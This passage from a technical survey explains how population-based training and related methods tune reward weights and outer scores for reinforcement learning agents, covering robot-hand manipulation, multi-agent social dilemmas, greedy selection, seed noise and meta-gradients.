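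In the fourth version, the researchers added two rewards for teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Players trained with these rewards were generally worse than those trained without them, and on average moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly.

A perfect search would have avoided this by setting both new weights to zero. Liu and colleagues write that population-based training appeared to struggle with the larger set of weights, perhaps because a population of 16 was too small. Each extra term adds a weight that the outer loop can set badly, so a designer can't safely add every reward that seems reasonable and rely on the search to discard the bad ones.

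## Choosing the score that the outer loop maximises

An outer loop can only find good reward weights if its score ranks the agents sensibly. In capture the flag and football, match results provided such a ranking at every stage of training, because even when both teams are unskilled, one can win by scoring accidentally. A robot working alone has no match results, so its designer has to define the score.

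A good outer score expresses the final goal, compares agents on equal terms, and separates better agents from worse ones even when nearly all of them still fail. It is hard to find one measurement that does all three. If a robot vacuum cleaner's goal is to return to its dock, the share of attempts that end on the dock expresses that goal exactly. But early in training all 20 robots may score zero, and copying one failing robot over another then achieves nothing. The average distance from the dock at the end of an attempt would separate the robots from the start. But it would rank a robot that always stops one metre short above one that docks half the time and otherwise ends up four metres away, because the second robot averages two metres.

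Some tasks come with a graded measurement. *InterReal* (2026) describes robots that learn to handle objects by imitating reference movements, while an outer loop learns the reward weights. The outer loop's reward is based on tracking error, the difference between the robot's movement and the reference. Even a robot that fails completely has a tracking error, so the outer loop can still compare sets of weights by how close they bring the robot to the reference.

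### A staged reward for robot hands

Picking up an object and turning it to a required position is harder to score. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) used PBT to teach this to simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands. Each arm and its hand have 23 joints in total, and the objects are boxes with sides of 3 to 30 cm.

The researchers set three kinds of task. In regrasping, the hand lifts the box from a table and holds it at a target position. In throwing, it tosses the box into a container that may be out of reach. In reorientation, it moves the box through a series of target positions and angles. Regrasping and reorientation also have two-arm versions, in which neither arm can finish the task alone, so a single network has to control 46 joints and pass the box from one hand to the other.

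After each success, the agent gets a new target. The episode ends at the first failure or after 50 successes, and the final goal is as many successes in a row as possible. In regrasping and reorientation, the box must come within 1 cm of its target, which an untrained hand almost never manages.

The internal reward therefore leads the agent through the task in stages:

- reaching: α_reach × the hand's new progress towards the box;
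- lifting: α_pick × the height of the box at each step until it passes 15 cm, then a single bonus, r_picked;
- moving: α_targ × the lifted box's new progress towards the target;
- success: a large bonus, r_success.

A penalty on fast joint movement completes the reward. PBT tuned the three weights and the two bonuses, but not this penalty.

"New progress" means coming closer to the target than at any earlier point in the attempt. A hand that backs away and returns gets no reward for the second approach, which prevents the exploit that the bicycle agent found. Hovering near the target gets no reward either.

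The stages also keep the reward terms from competing. Petrenko and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives the lifting and moving rewards together. It might slide the box to the edge of the table nearest the target, then never pick it up, to avoid dropping it.

The lifting term is less safe because it rewards height at every step. If height is in metres, the starting weight of 20 gives an agent 2.8 per step for holding the box at 14 cm. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever would be worth 280, slightly less than the bonus of 300 for raising the box past 15 cm. With a weight of 25, it would be worth 350, more than the bonus. Lifting the box also gives access to the later rewards, so the agent would still have a reason to lift it higher, but a weak learner that had never reached those rewards might not discover this.

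The published formula may differ from the one the agents trained on. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, compared it with the released code and found eight reward components, one of them multiplied by zero. Abuelsamen notes that researchers often revise code before or after releasing it, so such a difference does not mean the reported results are wrong.

### Comparing agents on equal terms

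Petrenko and colleagues ranked the population every 20 million steps. The top 30 per cent continued unchanged. The middle 40 per cent kept their networks but mutated their settings. The bottom 30 per cent copied the network and settings of a random agent from the top group, then mutated the settings. This method tries many more combinations of settings than the 2017 version of PBT, in which only the copies received new settings.

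At each mutation, a setting had a 20 per cent chance of changing. If it changed, the program multiplied or divided it by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. These changes avoid the slight downward bias of the 0.8 and 1.2 multipliers in capture the flag.

A new setting can make an agent worse at first, even if it helps later. For example, changing the discount factor makes the agent's predictions of future reward wrong. PBT therefore gave each mutated agent 50 million steps to adapt before acting on it again. It also did not act on any agent during the first 200 million steps, so that copies of one lucky agent could not take over the population early.

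Some agents started late because they had to wait for a free computer. The program compared their scores with those that other agents had achieved after the same amount of training, so it did not discard promising agents just because they had started late.

The largest difficulty arose because the researchers made the task easier at first. Agents began with a tolerance of 7.5 cm instead of 1 cm, and the program reduced an agent's tolerance by 10 per cent whenever a periodic check found that the agent was achieving more than three successes in a row. It takes 20 reductions to reach 1 cm. At any moment, agents therefore have different tolerances, and one with a loose tolerance can collect more successes than a better agent with a tight one.

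### Shaping the outer score

Petrenko and colleagues combined tolerance and successes in one outer score. If ε is an agent's current tolerance in centimetres and N is its number of consecutive successes, then

score = (7.5 − ε) / 6.5 + 0.01N, while ε is above 1

score = 1 + N, once ε reaches 1

The first part rises from 0 to 1 as the tolerance tightens, so PBT can use it to rank agents that are still far from the real task.

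| Tolerance | Consecutive successes | Outer score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 4 cm | 5 | 0.538 + 0.05 = 0.588 |
| 3.5 cm | 1 | 0.615 + 0.01 = 0.625 |
| 1 cm | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The agent at 3.5 cm ranks above the one at 4 cm, although it succeeded once and the other succeeded five times. This order depends on the weight of 0.01, which the researchers set by hand. With a weight of 0.02, the scores would be 0.635 and 0.638, and the order would reverse.

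Neither order is obviously better. The agent at 4 cm has passed the threshold of three successes, so its next check would tighten its tolerance to 3.6 cm, close to the other agent's. The agent at 3.5 cm might be about to improve or might be stuck.

The formula also measures progress in centimetres, which favours the early stages. The first reduction, from 7.5 to 6.75 cm, adds 0.115 to the score, as much as 11 or 12 extra successes. The nineteenth reduction, from about 1.13 to 1.01 cm, adds only 0.017, less than two successes, although fine control is probably harder to learn. A score that counted reductions instead would weight them equally and might select different agents.

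Petrenko and colleagues let PBT tune the weights in the internal reward, but they had to shape the outer score themselves, using a term for progress and a weight chosen by judgement.

A bad weight on the progress term does less harm in the outer score than in the internal reward. Agents never train on the outer score, so they can't learn to exploit its progress term directly. Once agents reach 1 cm, the full task, that term is the same for all of them, so only successes affect their ranking. A bad weight can still lead PBT to discard an agent that would have done best in the end.

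A designer can also keep the sparse score and prevent copying when the score carries no information. Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, the documentation for a later version of this algorithm, gives an example that ranks agents by consecutive successes alone. An agent counts as a leader or an underperformer only if its score differs from the average by at least a set margin. When every agent scores zero, none meets the margin and all continue training unchanged. This prevents random copying, but PBT can't help until at least one agent begins to succeed.

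### Eight agents against eight separate runs

To compare PBT fairly with training agents separately, Petrenko and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computing. On each task, they trained a population of eight agents with PBT and another eight separately, each of these from a different random start. Every agent had its own graphics processor and trained for 5 billion steps, which took 30 hours with one arm and 40 with two. They then compared the best agent from each group.

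PBT did better than the separate agents on all five tasks, and on three of them the separate agents achieved almost nothing. In one-arm reorientation, none of the eight separate agents reached the 1 cm tolerance. With two arms, the best PBT agent managed almost 40 of the possible 50 successes, more than the best one-armed PBT agent. It constantly had to pass the box between hands, and came to toss it more confidently.

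The researchers also trained larger populations, of 16 and 32 agents, on one-arm reorientation for 10 billion steps per agent. Each increase in population size sped up learning and improved the final result, and the best agent exceeded 42 successes.

Only the population of 32 found good agents with a higher discount factor. Its best agent sometimes put the box back on the table, turned it there and picked it up again. This is slower than turning the box in the hand, but the agent is less likely to drop it. Since a drop ends the episode, the slower method leads to more successes in the long run.

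All of this took place in simulation. Petrenko and colleagues warn that their agents move aggressively, at the robots' limits, and could damage real equipment. The outer score counts successes and does not include wear on the joints. Letting PBT tune the penalty on fast movement would probably not have solved this, because selection would favour a smaller penalty whenever faster hands succeeded more often. The researchers suggest control methods that restrict a robot to more cautious movements.

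### How much did the reward weights matter?

Petrenko and colleagues published the final settings of the best agent from one experiment, two-arm reorientation. All five reward values had risen.

| Part of the reward | Start | End | Change | Change relative to success bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching weight | 50 | 74.8 | +50% | +13% |
| Lifting weight | 20 | 22.1 | +11% | −16% |
| Lifting bonus | 300 | 414.4 | +38% | +4% |
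| Moving weight | 200 | 263.5 | +32% | 0% |
| Success bonus | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | +32% | – |

The general rise means little because the learning algorithm rescales returns to a standard size, so multiplying every reward by the same number barely affects training. The proportions between the terms can matter, but they stayed close to the ones the researchers had chosen.

All five multipliers lie between 1.1 and 1.5, so a single mutation could have produced each increase. The agent's ancestors may have gone through more changes, some of which cancelled out. But there is no sign in the final values that PBT discovered a very different reward.

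Small changes might still help. At the start, holding the box just below 15 cm was worth up to 280, and the bonus for lifting it higher was 300. With the final settings, these values were about 276 and 414. The agent therefore had less reason to stop halfway, but one agent's settings aren't enough to show that this is why it won.

Some of the other settings changed more. The limit on how far one update can move the policy rose from 0.1 to 0.256, and the number of times the agent trained on each batch of experience fell from two to one. The eight separate agents had neither these changes nor PBT's copying of networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward weights, as with the Atari agents.

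A later comparison suggests that these tasks don't need reward tuning. *SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024) trained six policies at once with a fixed reward. Five explored, and the sixth, the leader, learned from their experience as well as its own. The paper compared this method with PBT, which could change reward sizes, and with ordinary training of a single policy. The table gives the average number of successes over five repetitions, after about 20 billion steps.

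| Task | Single policy | PBT | SAPG, fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrasping | 1.25 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Throwing | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Reorientation | 2.85 | 23.2 | 38.6 |
| Two-arm reorientation | 1.73 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

PBT again did far better than a single policy on three of the four tasks, which independently supports the earlier results. But SAPG did better than PBT on all four without changing any reward weight. Its advantage was small in regrasping and large in both reorientation tasks.

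The comparison isn't entirely even. PBT had only six agents, fewer than Petrenko and colleagues used, and those agents divided the simulated experience between them. Singla and colleagues also report the better of two versions of their own method for each task. SAPG shares experience in a way PBT does not, so we can't tell from its success what the changing rewards contributed to PBT. Like the football study, this one lacks a run of the same population with fixed reward weights.

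On two easier tasks that involved turning a cube within one hand, PBT earned less reward than a single policy. Singla and colleagues explain that the default settings already worked well there, so PBT gained little from mutating them and mainly lost by dividing its simulations into six smaller groups.

PBT is still unusual in this field. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for teaching robot hands and found that only DexPBT used it. The robot simulator described in *Isaac Lab* (2025) now includes PBT, but the example in its documentation tunes eight settings of the learning algorithm and no reward weights.

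### Whose success counts?

When several agents share an environment, the designer also has to decide whether to score each agent by its own results or by the group's. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using games where each agent does best individually by acting in ways that hurt the group.

In Cleanup, five players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a separate pool of water, and clearing waste earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the apples run out. Players can also tag each other. A tag subtracts 1 from the tagger's reward and 50 from the victim's, so players can use it to punish.

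Each agent's internal reward was its own game reward plus an extra amount that depended on how all five players had been doing recently. A very small neural network calculated the extra amount using 14 numbers, which took the place of the 13 weights in capture the flag. PBT changed these numbers by adding or subtracting 0.1. Unlike multiplying by a positive factor, this can change a number's sign, so evolution could determine whether an agent was rewarded or penalised for other players' success.

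Wang and colleagues trained 50 agents and drew five to play each game. Agents without the extra reward did badly. The five players' combined reward settled at 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible.

When PBT ranked agents by their own returns and put them in random groups, agents that each evolved a separate extra reward did no better than agents without one in Cleanup, and only moderately better in Harvest.

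A simplified example shows why. Suppose that cleaning costs a player 4 apples in lost picking time but produces 10 more apples, which all five players share equally. Compared with a game in which nobody cleans, the results are:

| Players who clean | Change for each cleaner | Change for each other player | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| All five | +6 | – | +30 |

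In a mixed group, a cleaner always finishes 4 apples behind the players who don't clean. PBT therefore replaces the cleaner with a copy of one of those players, including that player's more selfish reward. The outer loop is selecting correctly for its score, but the population loses the cleaning that every player needs.

Wang and colleagues found two ways around this problem. One, which they call assortative matchmaking, keeps individual scores but groups similar agents together. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by how much time they had spent cleaning in the last game. In Harvest, they counted an agent as more cooperative if it had earned less than its group's average. In the example above, a cleaner among other cleaners gains 6, so selection on individual returns now favours it.

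These groups performed very well in both games when the agents had evolved rewards. Without evolved rewards, grouping agents was no better than the original PBT. Those agents still learned only from their own apples and penalties, so there were probably few cooperative agents to group.

This method depends on a measure of cooperation that the researchers designed for each game. The measure is another hand-made part of the outer loop, and it relies on the program having accurate information about how each agent has behaved.

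The second method needed no such measure. Wang and colleagues kept the policies and the extra rewards in two separate populations. For each game, the program drew five policies at random and gave them all the same extra reward. PBT ranked each policy by its own return and the extra reward by the total return of all five policies. This worked about as well as grouping cooperative agents.

Under both methods, a reward that encourages cleaning usually goes to players whose companions also clean, so players with that reward benefit from the cleaning. When all five players share one reward function, ranking reward functions by the players' average score gives the same order as ranking them by the group's total. Sharing a reward function may therefore matter as much as selecting on the group's result, but the experiment did not test the two separately.

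The evolved rewards also did no better than an earlier hand-designed reward that penalises inequality between players, with weights chosen by grid search. With evolution, the researchers did not have to design the reward in detail, but they still chose to make it depend on other players' results, and gave agents perfect knowledge of those results. A version based on the rewards players expected to receive was generally worse and less stable, probably because players predict their rewards poorly early in training.

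Different extra rewards evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, the extra reward was fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as making other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, the reward's two main weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage each other from picking too much. A designer who tuned the reward for one game and reused it in the other might have chosen badly.

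Selecting on the group's total also doesn't specify how the players should divide it. In Harvest, agents that shared a reward based on recent results divided the apples very equally. In Cleanup, the division tended to be less equal even when the total was high, since a group can do well while some players clean and others eat. An apple adds the same amount to the outer score whoever collects it, so a designer who wants equal shares has to include equality in the score.

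## Errors of the search: short horizons, noise and cost

PBT can misrank agents even with a good outer score, because it compares them long before they have finished learning, and often on only a few attempts. An agent may rank low because its reward weights take longer to improve performance, or because it had bad luck.

### Weights that pay off too late

PBT is greedy, meaning that at every check it favours the agents that score best at that moment. Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners are learning to dock. Robot A has a large reward for progress towards the dock. It learns quickly, but it drives straight at the dock and gets stuck behind furniture, so it never docks in more than 60 per cent of attempts. Robot B's progress weight is a tenth as large. It learns more slowly but can reach 90 per cent. After t million training steps, their success rates are

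A: 60 × (1 − 0.5^(t/5)) per cent

B: 90 × (1 − 0.5^(t/20)) per cent

| Training steps (millions) | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 26% |
| 20 | 56% | 45% |
| 30 | 59% | 58% |
| 40 | 60% | 68% |
| 80 | 60% | 84% |

The curves cross at about 31 million steps. If PBT checks the robots every 10 million steps, it replaces B with a copy of A at the first check. If the first check came at 40 million steps, it would replace A with a copy of B.

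The mistake can sometimes be undone, because the copy may get a smaller progress weight than A's. But reaching B's weight takes 11 cuts of 20 per cent, and each cut has to show a benefit within 10 million steps. A network that has learned to drive straight at the dock may also be slow to unlearn the habit.

The best-documented case of greediness involves the learning rate. Lowering it often raises an agent's score immediately, but the agent then explores less and may never find a better way of doing the task. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared PBT with random search on five simulated bodies that learn to move. Both methods used 32 agents and searched over the learning rate and the entropy cost, and PBT checked its agents every million steps. The table gives typical scores over seven repetitions for both methods and for MF-PBT,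 the paper's own method.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

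On Walker2D, PBT was ahead at 50 million steps and then barely improved, while random search more than doubled its score. By a billion steps, PBT had fallen behind on every task except Hopper. One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues explain that the humanoid can easily get stuck in behaviors such as running on one leg, because any change from them greatly lowers the reward at first.

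### Looking further ahead

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), two of PBT's inventors, proposed an early fix called FIRE PBT in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. It divides the population into groups. In the simplest version, the first group runs ordinary, greedy PBT, and the second ranks its members by how quickly their networks would improve if they switched to the first group's settings.

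To measure this, a separate worker called an evaluator copies a network from the second group and the settings of the best agent in the first. It then trains the network and records its score. To compare two evaluators, the program finds where both had reached the same score and checks which one climbed higher from there. If an evaluator's network is better than the network of the agent whose settings it copied, the agent takes over the evaluator's network. The greedy group can therefore benefit from networks that it would have discarded.

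Dalibard and Jaderberg tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 50 workers tuning the learning rate. New networks trained on the schedule that PBT found classified 71.7 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for the schedule that FIRE PBT found and 76.6 per cent for one tuned by hand. FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than PBT and random search on two simulated walking tasks.

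The method assumes that when two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. When two learning curves never reach the same score, it also assumes that progress under fixed settings only ever slows down. Sparse goals often break the second assumption. A robot that has never docked has a learning curve that is flat at zero but may rise steeply after its first success.

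Doulazmi and colleagues' method, MF-PBT, measures long-term performance rather than predicting it. It divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight. One group replaces its weak agents every 1 million steps, and the others do so every 10, 25 and 50 million steps. In the vacuum cleaner example, the group with the longest interval would keep robot B.

The groups also exchange agents. When an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group can copy that agent's network and settings. In the other direction, the slower group copies only the network and combines it with the settings of its own best agent, so a learning rate that fell too early doesn't spread to the slower groups. MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks, at both 50 million and a billion steps.

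Ordinary PBT also improved with longer intervals between checks, and most of these versions beat random search. But the best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, so a designer would have to find it for each task.

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) introduces IPBT, a method that adjusts the interval between checks automatically. The interval starts at 1 per cent of the training budget. When progress stalls or becomes too slow, IPBT restarts the population and doubles the interval. At each restart, it gives half the networks new random weights. It shrinks the other half's weights to a fifth of their values and adds noise, which preserves a weakened version of what those networks had learned.

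With populations of eight agents, IPBT did significantly better than four earlier versions of PBT, including FIRE PBT, across eight tasks, even when the researchers chose the best of four intervals for each earlier version on each task. A fifth version, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher than IPBT when tuned this way, but the difference was not statistically significant. FIRE PBT did worst, probably because eight agents are too few to divide into groups.

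None of these tests tuned separate reward weights. FIRE PBT tuned the learning rate and, for the walking tasks, a limit on how much the policy can change in one update. IPBT's reinforcement learning tests came closest, because their nine settings included a reward scale between 0.05 and 20. The scale multiplies the whole reward, so it can't raise the weight of docking relative to progress.

The repairs may still help with reward weights, since a large shaping reward, like a low learning rate, can raise scores early and hold them back later. But ordinary PBT can correct itself without them. In the football study, which used none of the repairs, the penalty for conceding fell almost to zero and later recovered.

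### Selecting on luck

Suppose a population has 30 agents, each of which would win half its games in the long run. Over 100 games, an agent's win rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 30 results lies about two standard deviations above the average, so the top agent will win about 60 of its 100 games. PBT would copy its reward weights, although they are no better than any other agent's. In another 100 games, the same agent would probably win about 50.

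Longer tests reduce this error. With 10,000 games per agent, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points and the best agent appears to win about 51 per cent. In the football population, an agent copied a rival's network when its expected win rate against that rival fell below 47 per cent. If that estimate had come from 100 games, an equally good agent would have scored 47 per cent or less nearly a third of the time. The study's small rating updates averaged out some of this noise.

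More games do not remove luck in training, however. The random seed is a number that fixes a run's chance events, such as the network's starting values and the actions it happens to try. With the same reward weights, an agent may find the dock early with one seed and never find it with another. The reward weights that PBT copies along with a lucky network may therefore not help the next robot.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured this problem for several tuning methods. They tuned learning algorithms on some seeds, then trained new agents with the chosen settings on ten other seeds. The two tasks were Acrobot (the two-part arm) and Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. The table gives the results of tuning on a single seed, and lower scores are better.

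| Task | Method | Score in tuning | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Random search | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot | DEHB | 71 | 341 |
| Acrobot | PB2 | 305 | 354 |
| Pendulum | Random search | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum | DEHB | 112 | 151 |
| Pendulum | PB2 | 78 | 841 |

DEHB is an evolutionary method that tests many settings in short runs and gives only the promising ones longer runs. PB2 is a version of PBT that uses a statistical model to choose new settings. On Pendulum, PB2 had the best score in tuning and by far the worst on new seeds. Its results on new seeds varied widely between tuning runs (standard deviation 580), so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But every method did worse on new seeds than in tuning, in both tasks.

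Testing each candidate on several seeds helped only up to a point. PB2's Pendulum score on new seeds improved from 841 to 171 when it tuned on three seeds instead of one, but it was 661 with five and 469 with ten. Eimer and colleagues conclude that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Hertel, Baldi and Gillen, 2020) also found that repeating runs did not produce settings that worked better across seeds. On the paper's two small balancing tasks, the best method was a statistical model that allowed for noise.

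Using very few seeds also makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 tuning experiments, and the conclusions varied more when the experimenters chose settings with three seeds than with 100.

Eimer and colleagues recommend reporting results only on seeds not used for tuning, and giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget. For an agent from PBT, testing on new seeds can mean two things. One is playing new games with the finished network, which measures how good that network is. The other is training new agents on the recorded reward weights, which a designer needs to do before reusing the weights, to find out whether they help.

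Chebykin and colleagues trained new networks with the schedules that IPBT had found. In image classification, the new networks did as well as the originals. On Humanoid, the typical score fell by about a quarter, from 9,272 to 6,939. They suggest that in unstable domains like reinforcement learning, PBT may be better treated as a way to train a network than as a way to find good settings.

### Proposing settings with a statistical model

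Ordinary PBT changes reward weights at random by 20 per cent, which makes little use of what the population has learned. Thirty agents with different weights produce 30 results at every check, but PBT uses these results only to decide which agents to copy.

Parker-Holder and colleagues' Population Based Bandits (PB2, 2020) uses these results to choose new settings as well. As Chebykin and colleagues describe it, PB2 records the time, each agent's settings and the change in the agent's score since the last check. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses these records to predict the improvement for any settings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. After copying, PB2 picks settings whose predicted improvement is large or very uncertain. In the vacuum cleaner example, if robots with small progress weights had improved most since the last check, PB2 could try a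 much smaller weight immediately instead of reaching it in steps of 20 per cent.

BG-PBT (Wan et al., 2022) extends this approach to whole-number settings and to choices such as network shape. It can also restart a population that has stopped improving and train the new networks to imitate the old ones. It starts with several times as many networks as it will keep and selects the best after the first check.

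Doulazmi and colleagues note that PB2 offers performance guarantees based on the theory of repeated choices with uncertain payoffs. These guarantees depend on the statistical model's assumptions being right, namely that similar settings produce similar improvements and that the relationship between settings and improvement changes gradually.

PB2's model also leaves out each network's history. It treats two robots with the same settings at the same time as equivalent, even if one already docks reliably and the other has never found the dock. Cutting the progress reward might help the first robot and ruin the second.

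The model doesn't stop the search from being greedy either. The improvements between checks add up to the final score, but choosing the largest improvement each time maximises that sum only if the choice doesn't reduce later improvements. In Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments, PB2 did as well as PBT or better on most tasks but fell behind random search in the long run. However, the experiments used 32 agents, and PB2 is mainly meant to improve on PBT in small populations.

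It is also unclear how well PB2 tunes many settings at once. On Acrobot, Eimer and colleagues found that its tuning score worsened from 94 with one setting to 193 with three and 305 with eleven. On Pendulum, the score improved from 207 with one setting to 106 with three and 78 with seven, but the result with seven settings was the one that collapsed on new seeds. A population tuning 13 reward weights would therefore need to be tested separately.

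### What theory can guarantee

Borghi and colleagues' analysis, in which networks learn much faster than settings change, also predicts how quickly a population should find the best setting. Let d(t) be the distance between the population's average setting and the best one, where t is the average number of times each agent has been replaced. For any error ε > 0 that the designer is willing to accept, strong enough selection gives

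d(t)² ≤ e^(−t) d(0)² + (1 − e^(−t)) ε/2.

If the average starts at a distance of 1 and the designer accepts a distance of 0.1, then ε is 0.01, and about five replacements per agent are enough. This is much faster than we would expect from the small random steps in capture the flag. One reason is that the theorem assumes a practically infinite population, in which some agents start as close to the best setting as we like, so selection only has to find and copy them. With 30 agents and 13 weights, probably none of them starts close.

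The theorem also assumes that there is a single best setting. "Best" has an unusual meaning here, because the analysis ranks settings by their effective fitness:

effective fitness of h = log(average of e^F)

Here F is the outer score, and the average covers all the networks that training with setting h might produce. The exponential gives high scores extra weight. Suppose one setting always leads to a score of 2, while another leads to 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both settings average 2, but the second has an effective fitness of about 3.3. Selection favours the second setting because the networks that happen to score 4 are copied more often.

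Borghi and colleagues trained 500 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. When they averaged each agent's score over more episodes, the rankings were more stable and the population learned faster. Averaging reduces the effect of luck within a run, but a setting that works for only half the seeds remains unreliable.

The theory does not explain how to avoid greediness, because it assumes that each network has settled before selection acts, when the learning curves can no longer cross. Borghi and colleagues leave unsettled training and finite populations to later work, and they give no rigorous proof for selection by rank, the method that most of the experiments in this section used. The theory also does not cover competitive games, where an agent's score changes as its opponents learn.

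### What a population costs

Training a population of N agents takes about as much compute as N independent training runs. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's walking experiments, one agent needed 3.2 days on one core of a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, and 3,200 days of ordinary processor time. A population of 50 needed 160 days of TPU core time and 160,000 days of ordinary processor time. The largest population in the robot-hand study used 0.32 trillion simulation steps.

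Eimer and colleagues found that the search for new settings itself took most methods less than five minutes in total. Choosing PBT's own settings can take far more compute, because trying four intervals between checks means training four populations. Testing the final reward weights on ten new seeds adds ten training runs.

Hand-tuning also uses compute that is easy to overlook. Eimer and colleagues report that the hand-tuned settings for one algorithm came from 810 training runs. DEHB matched or beat these settings with 64 runs, but the versions of PBT they tested were less consistent.

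A population also has to beat the same number of independent runs started from settings the designer already trusts. For robot hands, eight agents trained with PBT clearly beat eight trained separately. Doulazmi and colleagues made a similar comparison with 32 agents, all kept on the simulator's default settings, training them either separately or with PBT copying networks between them.

Copying helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, even though the settings never changed. On other tasks, PBT could do worse than the separate runs because repeated copying left the population with too little variety. Adding agents doesn't always solve this. In a preliminary experiment on Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32, possibly because a larger population finds a local optimum sooner.

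PBT's results on HalfCheetah and Walker2D got worse when it tuned the learning rate and entropy cost as well. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the fixed settings, because the tuned populations started from random values in a wide range. Still, it separates the benefit of copying from the benefit of tuning, which the football and robot-hand studies did not do.

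## Other ways to tune reward weights

Meta-gradient methods train a single agent instead of a population, and calculate which way to move each reward weight as the agent learns. Whole-run searches train an agent from start to finish on each set of weights before comparing the results. In a newer kind of search, a language model writes the entire reward as a program, and the search trains an agent on each program to find which works best.

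| Method | What it needs | How far ahead it looks | Training cost | What it leaves for the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT | a score that ranks partly trained agents | to the next check | one population | a network and a schedule of weights |
| Meta-gradients | a derivative through the learner's update | usually one update | one run, with extra work at each update | a reward that developed alongside one agent |
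| Whole-run search | a score for the finished agent | to the end of training | dozens to a thousand runs | one fixed set of weights |
| Language-model search | the same score, plus a description of the task and the simulator | to the end of training | up to hundreds of runs | a reward program |

### Calculating which way to move a weight

PBT finds out that a weight is too low by trying a higher one on another agent. A meta-gradient is the derivative of the outer score with respect to the reward weights, so it gives the direction without a second agent. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived it for agents whose networks learn by small steps in the direction that raises their expected return. If θ stands for the numbers in the policy network, w for the reward weights and α for the step size, then

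θ' = θ + α × ∂J_inner/∂θ

∂J_outer/∂w = ∂J_outer/∂θ' × ∂θ'/∂w

The first line is an ordinary learning step on the internal reward. The internal reward depends on w, so the new network θ' does too. The second line uses the chain rule to multiply the effect of θ' on the outer score by the effect of w on θ'. The program raises a reward weight a little if the result is positive and lowers it if the result is negative.

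The two-variable example from the section on PBT shows the calculation. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but a worker trains on 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²). Suppose that θ₁ is 0.9 and its weight h₁ is 0, so training ignores it. With a step size of 0.1, the learning step is

θ₁' = θ₁ − 0.1 × 2h₁θ₁

At h₁ = 0, the learning step leaves θ₁ at 0.9. A slightly higher h₁ would have reduced θ₁ at a rate of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 per unit of weight, and reducing θ₁ raises the true score at a rate of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The derivative of the true score with respect to h₁ is therefore (−0.18) × (−1.8) = 0.324. If the outer loop also takes a step of size 1, h₁ rises to 0.324, and the next learning step brings θ₁ down to about 0.84. Unlike PBT's multiplication, a meta-gradient can therefore move a weight away from zero.

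However, the final weights don't measure how much each variable matters. The derivative stays positive until h₁ reaches 5, because at that weight a single step takes θ₁ to zero. The derivative also shrinks as θ₁ shrinks, so h₁ stops rising once the problem is nearly solved, whatever its value. The weights [1, 1] would match the true score exactly, but the calculation doesn't favour them.

### A learned reward for Atari and walking robots

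Zheng and colleagues used the method to learn a whole reward function instead of a list of weights. A second neural network looked at the agent's observation and action and produced an extra reward:

internal reward = game reward + λ × learned reward

The policy trained on the sum of the game reward and the reward network's output, while the reward network trained only to increase the game reward the policy later earned. An earlier algorithm by Sorg, Singh and Lewis also used gradients to adjust rewards, but only for agents that plan with a fixed procedure instead of learning a policy.

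On 15 Atari games, agents with the learned reward beat ordinary agents on every game, and by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. On all but two games, they also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. But Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four values of another setting for each game, and reported the best results. The ordinary agents kept their default settings, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of 24 combinations. The researchers also still had to search for one reward weight, λ, in the usual way.

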